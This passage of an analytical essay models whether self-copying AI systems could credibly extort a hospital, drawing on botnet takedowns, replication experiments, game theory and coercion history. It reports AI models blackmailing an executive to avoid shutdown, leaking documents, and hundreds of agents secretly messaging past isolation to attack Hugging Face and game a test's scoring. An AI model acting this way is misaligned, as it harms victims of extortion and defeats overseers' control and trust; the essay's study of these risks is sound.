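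On removing copies, Anthropic points to Mirai, a botnet of home routers and security cameras that appeared in 2016. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, citing Anthropic's post, reports that 92 per cent of infections were gone within 14 days when internet providers quarantined infected customers, and that 74 per cent disappeared even when customers were not notified. One reason so many disappeared without notification is that Mirai was stored only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removed it. A restart would stop an AI copy that had saved its weights to storage, but the weights would remain. Whether the copy ran again would depend on whether it had set the device to start it.

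A 92 per cent clean-up works well against a botnet because it cuts the damage the botnet can do by about nine-tenths, but it works much less well against a threat that a single surviving copy could carry out. If there are ten copies and defenders remove each with 92 per cent probability, the survival formula gives a 57 per cent chance that at least one remains. A clean-up lasting fourteen days would also be far too slow for a hospital with a deadline on Friday.

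Defenders have better odds if each instance is spread over fifteen devices. If each device has an 8 per cent chance of escaping the clean-up, the chance that all fifteen devices of a particular instance escape is practically zero. The AI would then need the surviving devices to find each other and form new instances. A 92 per cent clean-up of two million devices would leave 160,000, enough for more than 10,000 new instances, but no test has shown that the surviving devices could do this.

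Zhou and Freeman warn that an AI of this kind would be hard to stop because it has no central point to shut off. Peer-to-peer botnets also lack one, because their infected machines pass orders to one another without a central server. In 2014 the FBI and its partners in other countries still broke up one such botnet, GameOver Zeus, which had infected hundreds of thousands of computers. The machines all communicated in the same way, and the FBI and its partners exploited this to redirect them to servers that the investigators controlled. The criminals could no longer send orders, although the malicious program stayed on many of the computers until their owners removed it.

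That approach would work only partly against copies of an AI. Criminals who lose contact with their botnet can't use it, but a copy that runs on its own weights doesn't need orders. It might still publish the records after being cut off from the other copies.

The closest experiment to an AI botnet took place in June 2026. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a program they built that devises a new attack for each machine it encounters and runs an open-weight model on the machines it captures. The program doesn't rely on an AI company's service, so no AI company can cut it off. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the program was tested in fifteen seven-day experiments on an isolated network of 33 machines. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 of them, in as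 many as seven generations.

The researchers had made the network vulnerable on purpose and had not tried to make the program stealthy, so the number is weak evidence of what would happen in a real search. It also overstates how many copies could survive independently. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter about AI research, notes that the program's model needs a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Infected machines without such a chip have to rely on one that has it, so removing a few well-equipped machines could disable many of the others. The same summary lists four measures that would stop the program from spreading: dividing up the network, revoking credentials, isolating infected machines and fixing the flaws it uses. Revoking a single credential can stop many copies at once, and it works on an AI that improvises just as it does on ordinary malware.

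### From copying to threatening

The experiments are mainly relevant to the fourth premise, that the hospital cannot disable every copy in time. They give the managers good reason to take hidden copies seriously if the AI runs on a small open-weight model and has had access to datacentre chips for even a day. The evidence is weaker for a closed frontier model, and weaker still for a fleet of television boxes built in the week since the theft.

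The experiments also touch on the first two premises, about what a surviving copy has and knows. Stolen records would add little to the size of a 119-gigabyte transfer, so an AI that can copy its weights can probably copy the records too, although none of the experiments included such a file. In Palisade's chain, each new copy received the original prompt, which told it what the researchers had asked for at the start but wouldn't have told it about a demand that an earlier copy had made along the way. Anthropic did try handing down notes. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that when a nine-billion-parameter model passed its notes from one generation to the next, its success rate at setting up on new hardware rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent. A note about the hospital's deadline could be passed on in the same way.

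These tests provide almost no evidence on the third premise, willingness. The researchers told the models to copy themselves, and Air and colleagues state that they measured whether a system can replicate, not whether it would choose to. They add that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even as the success rate it measured rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. None of these experiments combined replication with coercion, so no copy had to remember a demand, find out whether a victim had met it, and decide what to do after the first instance was gone.

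## Whether surviving copies would carry out the threat

Suppose the hospital refuses, and the hosting company shuts down the instance that sent the message. One copy survives on another server, with the records and a memory of the demand. Since the managers have already refused, publishing the records would gain the copy nothing and might help the police trace it. A copy that considered only future consequences would therefore not publish them, and managers who expected this could refuse without much fear.

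Publishing exposes the copy to some harm *k*, mostly the risk that somebody traces it, and brings it some benefit *b*. The copy has a reason to publish only if *b* is greater than *k*, and so far *b* is zero.

### Why a copy might publish anyway

A human extortionist may carry out a threat that failed so that the next victim will believe him. An AI with many copies could have a stronger reason to do this, because every copy that threatens somebody could benefit when one copy publishes. Suppose publishing costs the surviving copy the equivalent of $50,000 but makes each of twenty other hospitals 5 percentage points more likely to hand over an account worth $100,000. The copies together would then gain $100,000 on average, twice the cost.

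But a leak builds a reputation only if the other hospitals know who was responsible, and news of it doesn't reveal which model did it, or whether an AI was involved at all. The copies could sign their messages with a cryptographic key, so that anyone could check that the same key-holder had sent them all. The reputation would then belong to whoever held the key, including a human who stole it, and a copy without the key would have to build its own. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay by Anni Leskelä on how AI systems might bind themselves, adds that behaviour at low stakes is weak evidence of behaviour at high stakes. For example, leaking a dental clinic's files would be weak evidence that a copy would disrupt a hospital.

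The AI could also commit itself before the hospital answers, as Schelling advised. The dead man's switch is a crude way to do this, and game theorists have worked out a subtler one for players who can read each other's code.

The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 1. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program, and the programs read each other's code before choosing. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a program that cooperates if the other player's code is the same as its own and defects otherwise.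 If both players submit it, both get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium, which *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) defines as a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

The same device can support extortion. According to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), program equilibria can produce any individually rational outcome, meaning one that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself whatever the other did. The worst the AI can do to the hospital is publish the records, which would cost the hospital $10 million. So in one equilibrium the hospital pays nearly $10 million to prevent publication, and in another it pays nothing and the AI doesn't publish. The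 theory doesn't determine which equilibrium the two sides would reach, and they might reach neither. If the AI has bound itself to publish after a refusal and a legal ban on ransoms stops the hospital from paying, the AI publishes the records and nobody gains.

All this assumes that the hospital can read the AI's program and knows that this program is the one that will run. Nobody can find a commitment to publish by looking through an AI's billions of weights. Leskelä observes that no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain. Programs that compare code have the further weakness of depending on an exact match, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out. With copies of an AI, even an exact match could mislead, since two copies with identical weights may have opposite instructions.

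A program can also simulate its opponent to see what it does. Two programs that did this to each other would never finish, so *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses one that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other player. If that probability is 5 per cent, the chain of simulations ends after about twenty steps on average. The method works even on programs that are hard to interpret. In the hospital's case, outside experts could download the same open-weight model, put it in the AI's position a hundred times and count how often it published. But they would have to guess the AI's instructions and memory, and the model might behave differently if it suspected a test.

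Leskelä's essay covers several other ways for an AI to make its commitments believable. It could ask a more capable system to vouch for it, rely on a chain of agents that already trust one another, or delegate the job to an agent with different incentives, such as a copy whose only instruction is to publish after a refusal. Most of these methods require some effort from the other side, and a victim has little reason to help an extortionist prove that it is serious. Leskelä notes that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract binding him to kill his hostages. She concludes that AI systems will probably find it easier to commit to cooperation than to threats. The exception is simple automatic devices, which suit destructive threats well.

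A copy might also publish without calculating anything. Copying a model's weights copies the tendencies it acquired in training, so if one copy would publish after a refusal, the others probably would too. A copy could even reason that the others will choose as it does because they think exactly as it does, which game theorists call superrational reasoning. The surviving copy might then conclude that if it backs down, every copy in its position will back down, and no hospital will ever need to pay.

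Similarity between copies can just as easily weaken the AI's threats. If the model tends not to carry out threats, all its copies share that tendency, and a hospital that discovered this could ignore threats from all of them. The superrational argument also requires a very strong kind of similarity. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* points out that nothing in a program equilibrium guarantees that two identical programs would still have been identical if one had chosen differently. Two copies of an AI that have worked separately for a week also have different memories, so one could give in while the other did not.

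Finally, one copy can publish the records for the benefit of the others. A human who carries out a threat risks his own freedom, but if the police trace and delete one copy out of fifty, the other forty-nine can carry on. The AI as a whole loses little, which lowers *k*. The copy still has no reason to publish if doing so helps neither itself nor the others. Expendability therefore matters mainly when the copies have a reputation to protect, and only if the publishing copy cares about the others' success. A model that cares only about the task in its own context would treat its deletion as a failure.

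### Asking again

While the records are still private, a surviving copy can repeat the demand instead of publishing them. It can write again on Saturday, attach a new page of records and set another deadline. The managers then have to decide again, knowing that shutting down one server didn't work. Sending the message carries some risk of exposure, but it takes far less resolve than publishing.

The copy could also carry out the threat in instalments, publishing fifty patients' records a day until the hospital pays. Each instalment does some harm but leaves most of the harm still to come, so the hospital still has a reason to pay. The copy can therefore gain from carrying out part of its threat, though it would gain nothing from publishing everything at once.

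Repeating a demand is less effective if the AI did not carry out its earlier threat. Suppose the managers think the AI is equally likely to be determined, publishing after 90 per cent of refusals, or hesitant, publishing after 10 per cent. If the deadline passes and no records appear, the chance that the AI is determined falls from 50 to 10 per cent. The managers can also use the extra time to change passwords and warn patients, so the second threat is less harmful than the first.

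### How copying can weaken resolve

Extra copies can make an AI less willing to carry out its threat, because the copies most likely to survive have the strongest reason to hold back. A lone instance that investigators have already traced loses almost nothing by publishing in its last minutes. But publishing might expose a copy on a server that nobody has found, and if that copy leaves quietly instead, it can try another hospital next month.

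Each copy may also leave the job to another. Suppose that every copy gains *b* if at least one of them publishes, but only the ones that publish pay the cost *k*. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Let *h* be the probability that any one copy holds back. If the copies can't communicate and all follow the same rule, they settle at the point where publishing and waiting are equally attractive:

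*b* − *k* = *b* × (1 − *h*ⁿ⁻¹).

This means that *h*ⁿ⁻¹ equals *k*/*b*, and the probability that all *n* copies hold back is (*k*/*b*) raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1). If *k* is a fifth of *b*, a lone copy always publishes. The chance that no copy publishes is 4 per cent with two copies and 17 per cent with ten, and it approaches 20 per cent as the number grows. The effect is modest, and copies that can communicate can avoid it by assigning one of them to publish.

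The hospital might also find one copy easier to bargain with than another. If two copies hold the records and the managers can reach both, one may settle for a month of computing time while the other wants a year. The managers could use the smaller demand to resist the larger one, although a deal with one copy would help little if the other could still publish the records.

### Blackmail tests in 2025 and 2026

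In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment", its term for harmful actions that AI agents choose themselves. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib 2025) describes how the researchers gave 16 models from several companies the job of managing email at a fictional firm. Each model learned from the emails that an executive named Kyle planned to shut it down and replace it, and that he was having an affair. Nobody told the models to use blackmail, and in some versions Kyle's colleagues had already tried and failed to change his mind about replacing the model.

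Most of the leading models blackmailed Kyle anyway. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. When the researchers removed the threat of replacement, none of the models blackmailed anyone.

Repeated runs of one model are a good stand-in for copies that can't communicate, since they have the same weights and face the same situation. But about four in a hundred runs of Claude Opus 4 did not resort to blackmail. Runs can differ because models usually choose each word partly at random, and a small difference early on can lead to a different decision. If a model blackmails with probability *r*, two separate runs make the same choice with probability *r*² + (1 − *r*)². That is 92 per cent when *r* is 96 per cent, 67 per cent when *r* is 79 per cent, and 50 per cent when *r* is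 50 per cent. This probability is one way to measure the correlation between copies, which is the degree to which copies facing the same choice choose the same way.

A few reluctant copies do little to weaken a threat, because one willing survivor is enough to carry it out. They weaken a promise more, because any one of them can break it. In the earlier example, the search caught each copy with 90 per cent probability. If there are ten copies and every survivor is certain to publish, the chance of harm is 65 per cent. If each survivor would publish with 96 per cent probability, the chance falls only to 64 per cent. Even if the model publishes after only 5 per cent of refusals, with fifty copies facing the same search there is a 22 per cent chance that at least one will publish.

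However, the hospital doesn't know how willing the model is, so the correlation between copies matters. Suppose the managers think it equally likely that copies of this model would publish 95 per cent of the time or 5 per cent of the time. The chance that a single surviving copy publishes is then 50 per cent. If ten copies survive, the chance that at least one publishes is 70 per cent. With ten unrelated AI systems, each with its own 50 per cent chance, it would be 99.9 per cent. The risk is lower with copies because they may all be unwilling.

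The 2025 study is weaker evidence about resolve than its numbers suggest. It measured whether models would make a threat, not whether they would carry it out after a refusal. When the models wrote to Kyle, the threat could still have prevented the shutdown. The scenarios also left them few other options, as Salib points out, and the models misbehaved less often when they suspected a test. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) likewise notes that the models blackmailed more often when their written reasoning treated the situation as real.

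One result, though it involved a replacement rather than a copy, is a reason to doubt that instances will readily sacrifice themselves for others with the same aims. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that in a separate Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in 84 per cent of runs even when told that its replacement would be more capable and share its values. A model that cared only about its goals would have had little reason to resist such a successor. However, Opus 4 may not have believed the description. In one run of the June study, it objected that nobody could verify a similar claim about its replacement.

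The Jerusalem Post reports that, according to Anthropic, its models have not engaged in blackmail during testing since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. But a good score can exaggerate the improvement when a model has trained on scenarios like those in the test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* says the company brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate on this test close to zero by training it on artificial scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Anthropic got the same improvement on the test from a dataset about 1/28 the size, in which the AI advises someone facing a dilemma. It expects that kind of training to carry over better to new situations.

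The results for other models and other kinds of misbehaviour are less reassuring. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* cites a later test in which ten models used blackmail in 39 per cent of runs on average. The rate fell to about 1 per cent when the models had an outside channel for raising their concerns. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as agents.

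Training can make every copy of a developer's next model less willing to threaten people, but it doesn't change copies of an older model already on other people's servers. An AI that has hidden copies of itself probably runs on open weights, which others can retrain, so the scores of the latest closed models are weak evidence that the hospital is safe.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of instances of one model made contact with each other and decided, one by one, whether to join an attack. The incident was an accident, not an experiment. METR, which evaluates AI systems, later investigated it with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

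METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for other ways to pass. On 8 July, one of these agents discovered that it could leave messages for others in the names of folders on a shared server, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated.

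By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the website for open-weight models, mainly hoping to learn how the test would score them. Around 95 per cent of the attacking agents were instances of one unreleased model, which OpenAI calls highly persistent, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

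The incident involved no threat against a person. The agents made no demands of Hugging Face and never had to decide whether to punish a refusal. One agent considered emailing a researcher to request access to a dataset and asked the others for consent. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the first agent dropped the idea.

The incident does show that one instance will take over work that another has started. The agent that set up the message board had only a limited computing budget left when a newer instance appeared with the same task and a much larger budget. The older agent sent its notes to the newer one so that it could continue the research. The newer agent then organised hundreds of agents and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. An AI that was about to run out of money could pass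 on a demand, a deadline and a set of stolen records in the same way.

Another agent took over without a handover. Its team had put one member in charge of a shared file, and when the file vanished, that member didn't respond. The agent had its own copy but hesitated to break the team's rule by restoring it. It checked how long a different agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The member in charge later returned and thanked it. A copy of the hospital's AI that lost contact with the instance handling the demand could reason in much the same way.

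Some agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing the test but would give the others useful information. One agent promised to do this and then tried to delay for two hours. Another urged it to go ahead, writing "please honor commit" and arguing that its own chances were already poor while the results could help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent eventually reasoned that keeping its word was fairer. METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

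Agents with more to lose were harder to persuade. The organisers of the experiments often looked for volunteers with little budget left. The agent that had first proposed one type of experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before finishing its task, because it judged the risk to itself greater than the benefit to the others. This fits the idea that copies with a future to protect have less resolve. However, one agent with a very large budget left agreed to sacrifice its chances after others urged it to.

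The agents thought their experiments and the attack might produce something useful, whereas a copy that publishes the hospital's records after a refusal gets nothing from the hospital. The agents' willingness to make sacrifices for information may therefore not extend to carrying out a failed threat.

### Same weights or same messages

Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it. At least one refused to take any part because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. The agents were in constant contact, which can lead even people who are not copies of each other to act alike, so the 90 per cent figure may not measure how alike copies of one model are.

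Messages had a large effect. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. After another agent reproduced the method and posted it, hundreds switched to the attack within hours. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and found that 97 wanted access to the scoring system or information about it, 25 had received an assignment or were dividing up the work, and 21 wanted to help the others. METR did not check this sorting carefully, and GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". The instances of GPT-5.6 Sol that joined had different weights from the majority, so agents did not need the same weights to take part.

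Some of the similarity between the agents appeared before they had influenced each other. The agent that set up the main message board didn't know that others had started a different one about five hours earlier. Two agents also invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and METR believes that the second agent hadn't seen the first one's mailbox. Mailboxes later spread by communication too, when another agent found one and explicitly copied the idea. METR also noticed that agents immediately understood messages that seemed to leave out essential context, perhaps because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. But the similar tasks may have mattered as much as the weights, since any capable agents with the same tools might have found the same way around the same obstacle.

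The 533 agents were not a random sample of copies either. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 used the board, most of them because they had impossible tasks and were already looking for ways to cheat. The high turnout shows what instances do when they are already breaking the rules together, not what an instance would do if it had the same opportunity alone.

To separate the two causes, researchers would have to put many copies of a model in the same situation, first in isolation and then with a way to communicate. METR could not try this because OpenAI had deactivated the main model and locked it away. The blackmail tests cover the first condition for older models, and their results depended heavily on the model and the situation. Salib reports that in another part of the 2025 study, Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked confidential documents in 4 per cent of runs, while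 GPT-4.1 did so in at least 99 per cent.

The cause determines whether the hospital would benefit from cutting the copies off from each other. Blocking their shared mailbox would help if messages produce most of the willingness to carry out the threat, because hesitant survivors would have nobody to press them. If the weights produce it, isolated copies would publish about as often as connected ones. Isolation could also backfire by silencing any copy that might have objected, as one agent did when another wanted to email a researcher.

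## Why more copies make a promise of restraint harder to believe

If the managers have worked out the survival odds and are considering paying, they would be buying only the AI's restraint. If they expect the records to leak whatever they do, they should keep the money. Schelling saw the same thing with his children, who defied him once they could see that he was already angry, since obeying would no longer spare them his anger.

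### Credible threats that failed

Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, argues that governments face an assurance dilemma, in which steps that make a threat more credible tend to make the promise of restraint less credible.

Powerful states often fail at coercion. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on nuclear weapons programmes, cites three counts in which US threats succeeded 18, 29 and 31 per cent of the time. Stronger states in general got what they demanded in 36 per cent of cases. These rates alone don't show that weak assurances caused the failures. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, the political scientist Todd Sechser suggests another explanation, that strong states demand more and so run a greater risk of refusal.

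Records of what the targets thought are better evidence. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States used sanctions to press Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq destroyed its programme and let inspectors in, but it disclosed only what it thought foreign governments already knew. Over the 1990s its leaders concluded that the sanctions would stay no matter how much Iraq complied. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he chose to defy the United States. In the hospital example's terms, he thought *p* and *q* were equal.

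Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear programme in 2003. The invasion of Iraq that year made him ask for assurances, but it did not directly frighten him into the decision. The United States and Britain kept people who might wreck a deal out of the talks. They also showed Libya some of their intelligence, so Gaddafi knew a confession would reveal little new. Eight years after the deal, American and British aircraft helped to topple him.

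Iran is a partial exception. In 2003 it scaled back its work on a nuclear weapon although nobody had tried to reassure it, but it also moved some of the programme underground. This fits the rule for when a target should pay, which multiplies leverage by the damage. A hospital might pay on a fairly poor promise if it feared for its intensive care unit, but it would want a much better one if it feared a leak of old invoices. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* likewise finds threats useful in many disputes but assurances necessary only where war would follow without them. If an AI has already robbed the hospital, the managers have more reason than most targets to want an assurance.

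The closest parallel to a copied AI is a group of coercers with the same target, each able to do harm by itself. Giving in to one may not stop another. According to *When Do Threats Work?*, Iran entered the talks that led to its 2015 nuclear deal only after the threat of an attack by Israel, which was not part of those talks, had receded.

### Power and promises in a survey experiment

Cebul and colleagues tested whether power strengthens threats and weakens promises. In March 2018 they gave 1,028 people in the United States a story set in 2025. In the story, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan, and threatens to pressure nearby American forces if the United States refuses. The researchers randomly varied whether China was stronger or weaker than the United States in the region, and whether it had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam about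 other islands or pressed Vietnam for further concessions.

Respondents rated on five-point scales how likely China was to act if the United States refused, and how likely it was to make trouble even if the United States gave in. Chinese military superiority made the threat about 0.4 points more credible and the promise about 0.2 points less credible. A record of keeping the agreement with Vietnam made the promise about 0.3 points more credible and had no clear effect on the threat's credibility. That record also made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist.

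Power still helped China overall in this story, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the promise. But the typical respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so power could still make the threat much more convincing. Cebul and colleagues suggest that if a target already believes the threat, more power might add little to it and do more damage to the promise. Their survey did not test this, and its respondents had nothing at stake.

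As an AI gains copies, each new one should add less to the credibility of its threats but still weaken its promises. With fifty copies, the chance that at least one survives the hospital's search is already 99.5 per cent, so a fifty-first barely makes the threat more credible, but it is another copy that could break the promise.

### One copy can break the promise

In August 1757 the French general Montcalm accepted the surrender of a British garrison at Fort William Henry, in what is now New York State, and agreed to let its 2,300 soldiers leave. His Native allies had travelled hundreds of miles for plunder, their only pay, and did not consider themselves bound by the terms. Some of them attacked the retreating column and caused dozens of casualties. Montcalm seems to have meant his promise, but he could keep it only if everyone on his side held back.

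A threat needs much less agreement among the copies than a promise of restraint does. If fifty copies of the AI have the records and forty-nine would rather leave the hospital alone, the fiftieth can still publish them. The AI keeps its promise only if all fifty hold back.

A copy that had lost contact with the others could also break the promise by mistake. It might publish on Friday because it never learned that the hospital had paid. The AI could prevent this by telling its copies to publish only if they hear of a refusal, but then investigators could stop them from publishing by blocking their messages.

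Let *e* be the probability that any one copy breaks the promise after the hospital has paid. If the copies decide independently, all *n* of them keep it with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, so harm follows payment with probability

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If the hospital refuses instead, harm follows whenever at least one copy survives the search, assuming that any survivor would publish. As before, the probability of that is 1 − *d*ⁿ, where *d* is the chance of disabling any given copy in time. The AI's leverage, the gap between these two probabilities, is

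(1 − *e*)ⁿ − *d*ⁿ.

In an invented example, *d* is 90 per cent and *e* is 2 per cent. The damage is again $10 million, but the AI now demands an account worth $4 million, so the hospital should pay only if leverage is above 40 percentage points.

| Copies | Chance of harm if the hospital refuses | Chance of harm if it pays | Leverage (points) | Most it should pay | Should it pay $4 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
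| 1 | 10.0% | 2.0% | 8.0 | $0.8 million | No |
| 10 | 65.1% | 18.3% | 46.8 | $4.7 million | Yes |
| 19 | 86.5% | 31.9% | 54.6 | $5.5 million | Yes |
| 50 | 99.5% | 63.6% | 35.9 | $3.6 million | No |
| 100 | almost 100% | 86.7% | 13.3 | $1.3 million | No |

With one copy, the AI's promise is fairly reliable but its threat is weak. Going from one copy to ten raises the chance of harm after refusal by 55 percentage points and the chance of harm after payment by only 16, so the AI gains leverage. Its leverage peaks at nineteen copies and then falls, because the threat is already close to certain to be carried out while the promise keeps getting less reliable. With fifty copies, the hospital should refuse even though the records will almost certainly leak, because they would probably leak after payment too and the hospital would also have lost $4 million. On these numbers, it should pay if there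 are between 8 and 44 copies and refuse otherwise.

The hospital can justify paying only $3.6 million to an AI with fifty copies, because the chance of harm after payment rises with every copy. If that chance stayed at 10 per cent however many copies there were, the hospital could justify paying almost $9 million.

The best number of copies for the AI depends on how reliable each one is. If *e*, the chance that a given copy breaks the promise, were half a per cent, leverage would peak at 82 percentage points with about thirty copies. If *e* were 10 per cent, each copy would be as likely to break the promise as to escape the search, and the AI would have no leverage however many copies it had.

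The formula also makes bluffing less attractive. Claiming to have a hundred hidden copies makes an AI's threat more frightening, but managers who believe the claim must also believe that a hundred copies would have to honour the deal.

The promise is harder to believe the longer it has to last, just as it is with more copies. The AI can carry out its threat in a minute, but it has to keep its promise for as long as the records could hurt anyone. If *e* is 2 per cent a year, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of ten copies breaks the promise within five years, the same as for fifty copies within one year.

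All these figures assume that the hospital stops searching once it has paid. If its helpers quietly go on removing copies, each copy has a 10 per cent chance of escaping and a 2 per cent chance of breaking the promise if it does. With fifty copies, the chance of harm falls from 64 per cent to about 10 per cent, which makes paying much more attractive. But the AI could also demand an end to the search. And a copy that noticed others disappearing might decide that the hospital had broken the deal, and one such copy could publish everything.

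### When the copies act as one

The previous section found some evidence that copies choose alike, though not always. If all of them always made the same choice, *e* would count only once, however many copies there were, and leverage would be

(1 − *e*) − *d*ⁿ.

With fifty copies, the figure is 97 points instead of 36, so the hospital should be willing to pay up to $9.7 million. An AI that already has fifty copies would therefore gain far more by getting them to act as one than by adding fifty more.

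Similarity between copies can make the promise easier to believe even if the copies don't always act identically. Suppose the managers know that every copy has the same *e*, but think it equally likely to be zero or 4 per cent, an average of 2 per cent. The chance that all fifty copies keep the promise is then 56 per cent, against 36 per cent when the managers are sure that *e* is 2 per cent. It is higher because there is now an even chance that none of the copies would ever break the promise.

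### A second demand from another copy

Once the hospital has paid, a copy gains nothing by publishing the records, and doing so might help the police find it. Demanding a second account is a more tempting way to break the promise because the copy could gain from it, and every copy with the records can make such a demand. The instance that negotiated may have received the first account, while a copy on another server still has its own bills to pay.

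Suppose each copy has a 3 per cent chance of making another $4 million demand. The chance of at least one more demand is then 26 per cent with ten copies and 78 per cent with fifty. If the hospital would pay every time, it should expect to spend another $1.2 million with ten copies, or $5.2 million including the first payment. In the table, the promise is worth $4.7 million with ten copies, so the hospital should refuse the first demand. It should also refuse with any other number of copies. More copies increase the AI's leverage up to a point, but they also increase the expected cost of later demands, and the promise is never worth the total cost.

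Giving in to one demand can invite another. In the autumn of 1939, Stalin demanded land and naval bases from Finland to protect Leningrad. Finland refused, fought for more than three months, and had to give up more territory than Stalin had asked for. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) uses this crisis to illustrate how appeasing an aggressor damages a weak state's reputation. A strong state could compensate for that damage by asking for less or offering something in return, but Sechser argues that strong states tend to underestimate it.

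*A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* sets out this reasoning in a two-round model where the coercer doesn't know how tough the target is. In the hospital example, a frightened hospital might be willing to pay up to $6 million in a dispute that could never recur, and a stubborn one up to $2 million. If the frightened hospital pays $6 million, the AI learns that it is frightened and can demand $6 million again. If the frightened hospital refuses, the AI takes it for a stubborn one and demands only $2 million next time. Refusing therefore saves the hospital $4 million in the second round.

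Let *w* be the most that the frightened hospital would pay in a one-off dispute, *t* the most that the stubborn one would pay, and *δ* the present value of what is at stake in the second dispute compared with the first, allowing for the chance that it never happens. The most that the frightened hospital should pay in the first round is

*w* − *δ*(*w* − *t*).

If *δ* is one half, the limit falls from $6 million to $4 million. Copies raise *δ*, because any one of them could start the second round.

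Evidence from states supports the general idea. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, studied more than 200 coercive threats and found that coercers with limited ability to make further challenges succeeded more often. This is a correlation, and those coercers may have differed in other ways, such as by asking for less.

Cebul and colleagues doubt that reputation is needed to explain why targets refuse demands. They suggest that a target may expect more demands whatever it does, so it keeps what it has for as long as it can. For a hospital facing demands from copies of an AI, the better explanation depends on whether the copies share information. If they do, they all learn from one payment that the hospital gives in, and a refusal might deter them all. If they don't, a refusal influences only the copy that receives it. The others may still make demands, and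 paying the first copy won't stop them.

### Whether even one AI would keep its word

So far *e* has been an assumption. Researchers disagree about whether it would be small even for a single AI, although their main example is a deal with humanity rather than a threat against a hospital. In that deal, people would let a young AI grow into a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, and the AI would promise to spend a share of the universe's resources on them in return.

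Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the AI would break such a promise. People keep their word partly out of a sense of honour. Yudkowsky and Soares think this sense evolved because a good reputation was useful among people who dealt with one another repeatedly, and because evolution could more easily produce a general dislike of cheating than a talent for cheating only when it would benefit them. They argue that training an AI is unlikely to produce the same general dislike.

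The AI would also have no practical reason to keep its word, since nobody could punish a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to the European colonists who broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist. They accept that some people keep promises even when nobody can punish them for breaking them, but they don't expect an AI to share whatever motivates those people.

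Their third argument is that even if some AIs would keep the promise, the people making the deal couldn't tell which ones. In their example, a dealer asks $8,000 for a used car that is worth $10,000 if it runs and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer who can't tell good cars from bad should pay only if at least 80 per cent of such cars run, and a clever dealer who notices that the buyer can't tell will bring out a bad one. *Can’t we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, a shorter page from the same supplement, adds that an AI gains nothing by being one that keeps its word if people treat it the same as one that doesn't.

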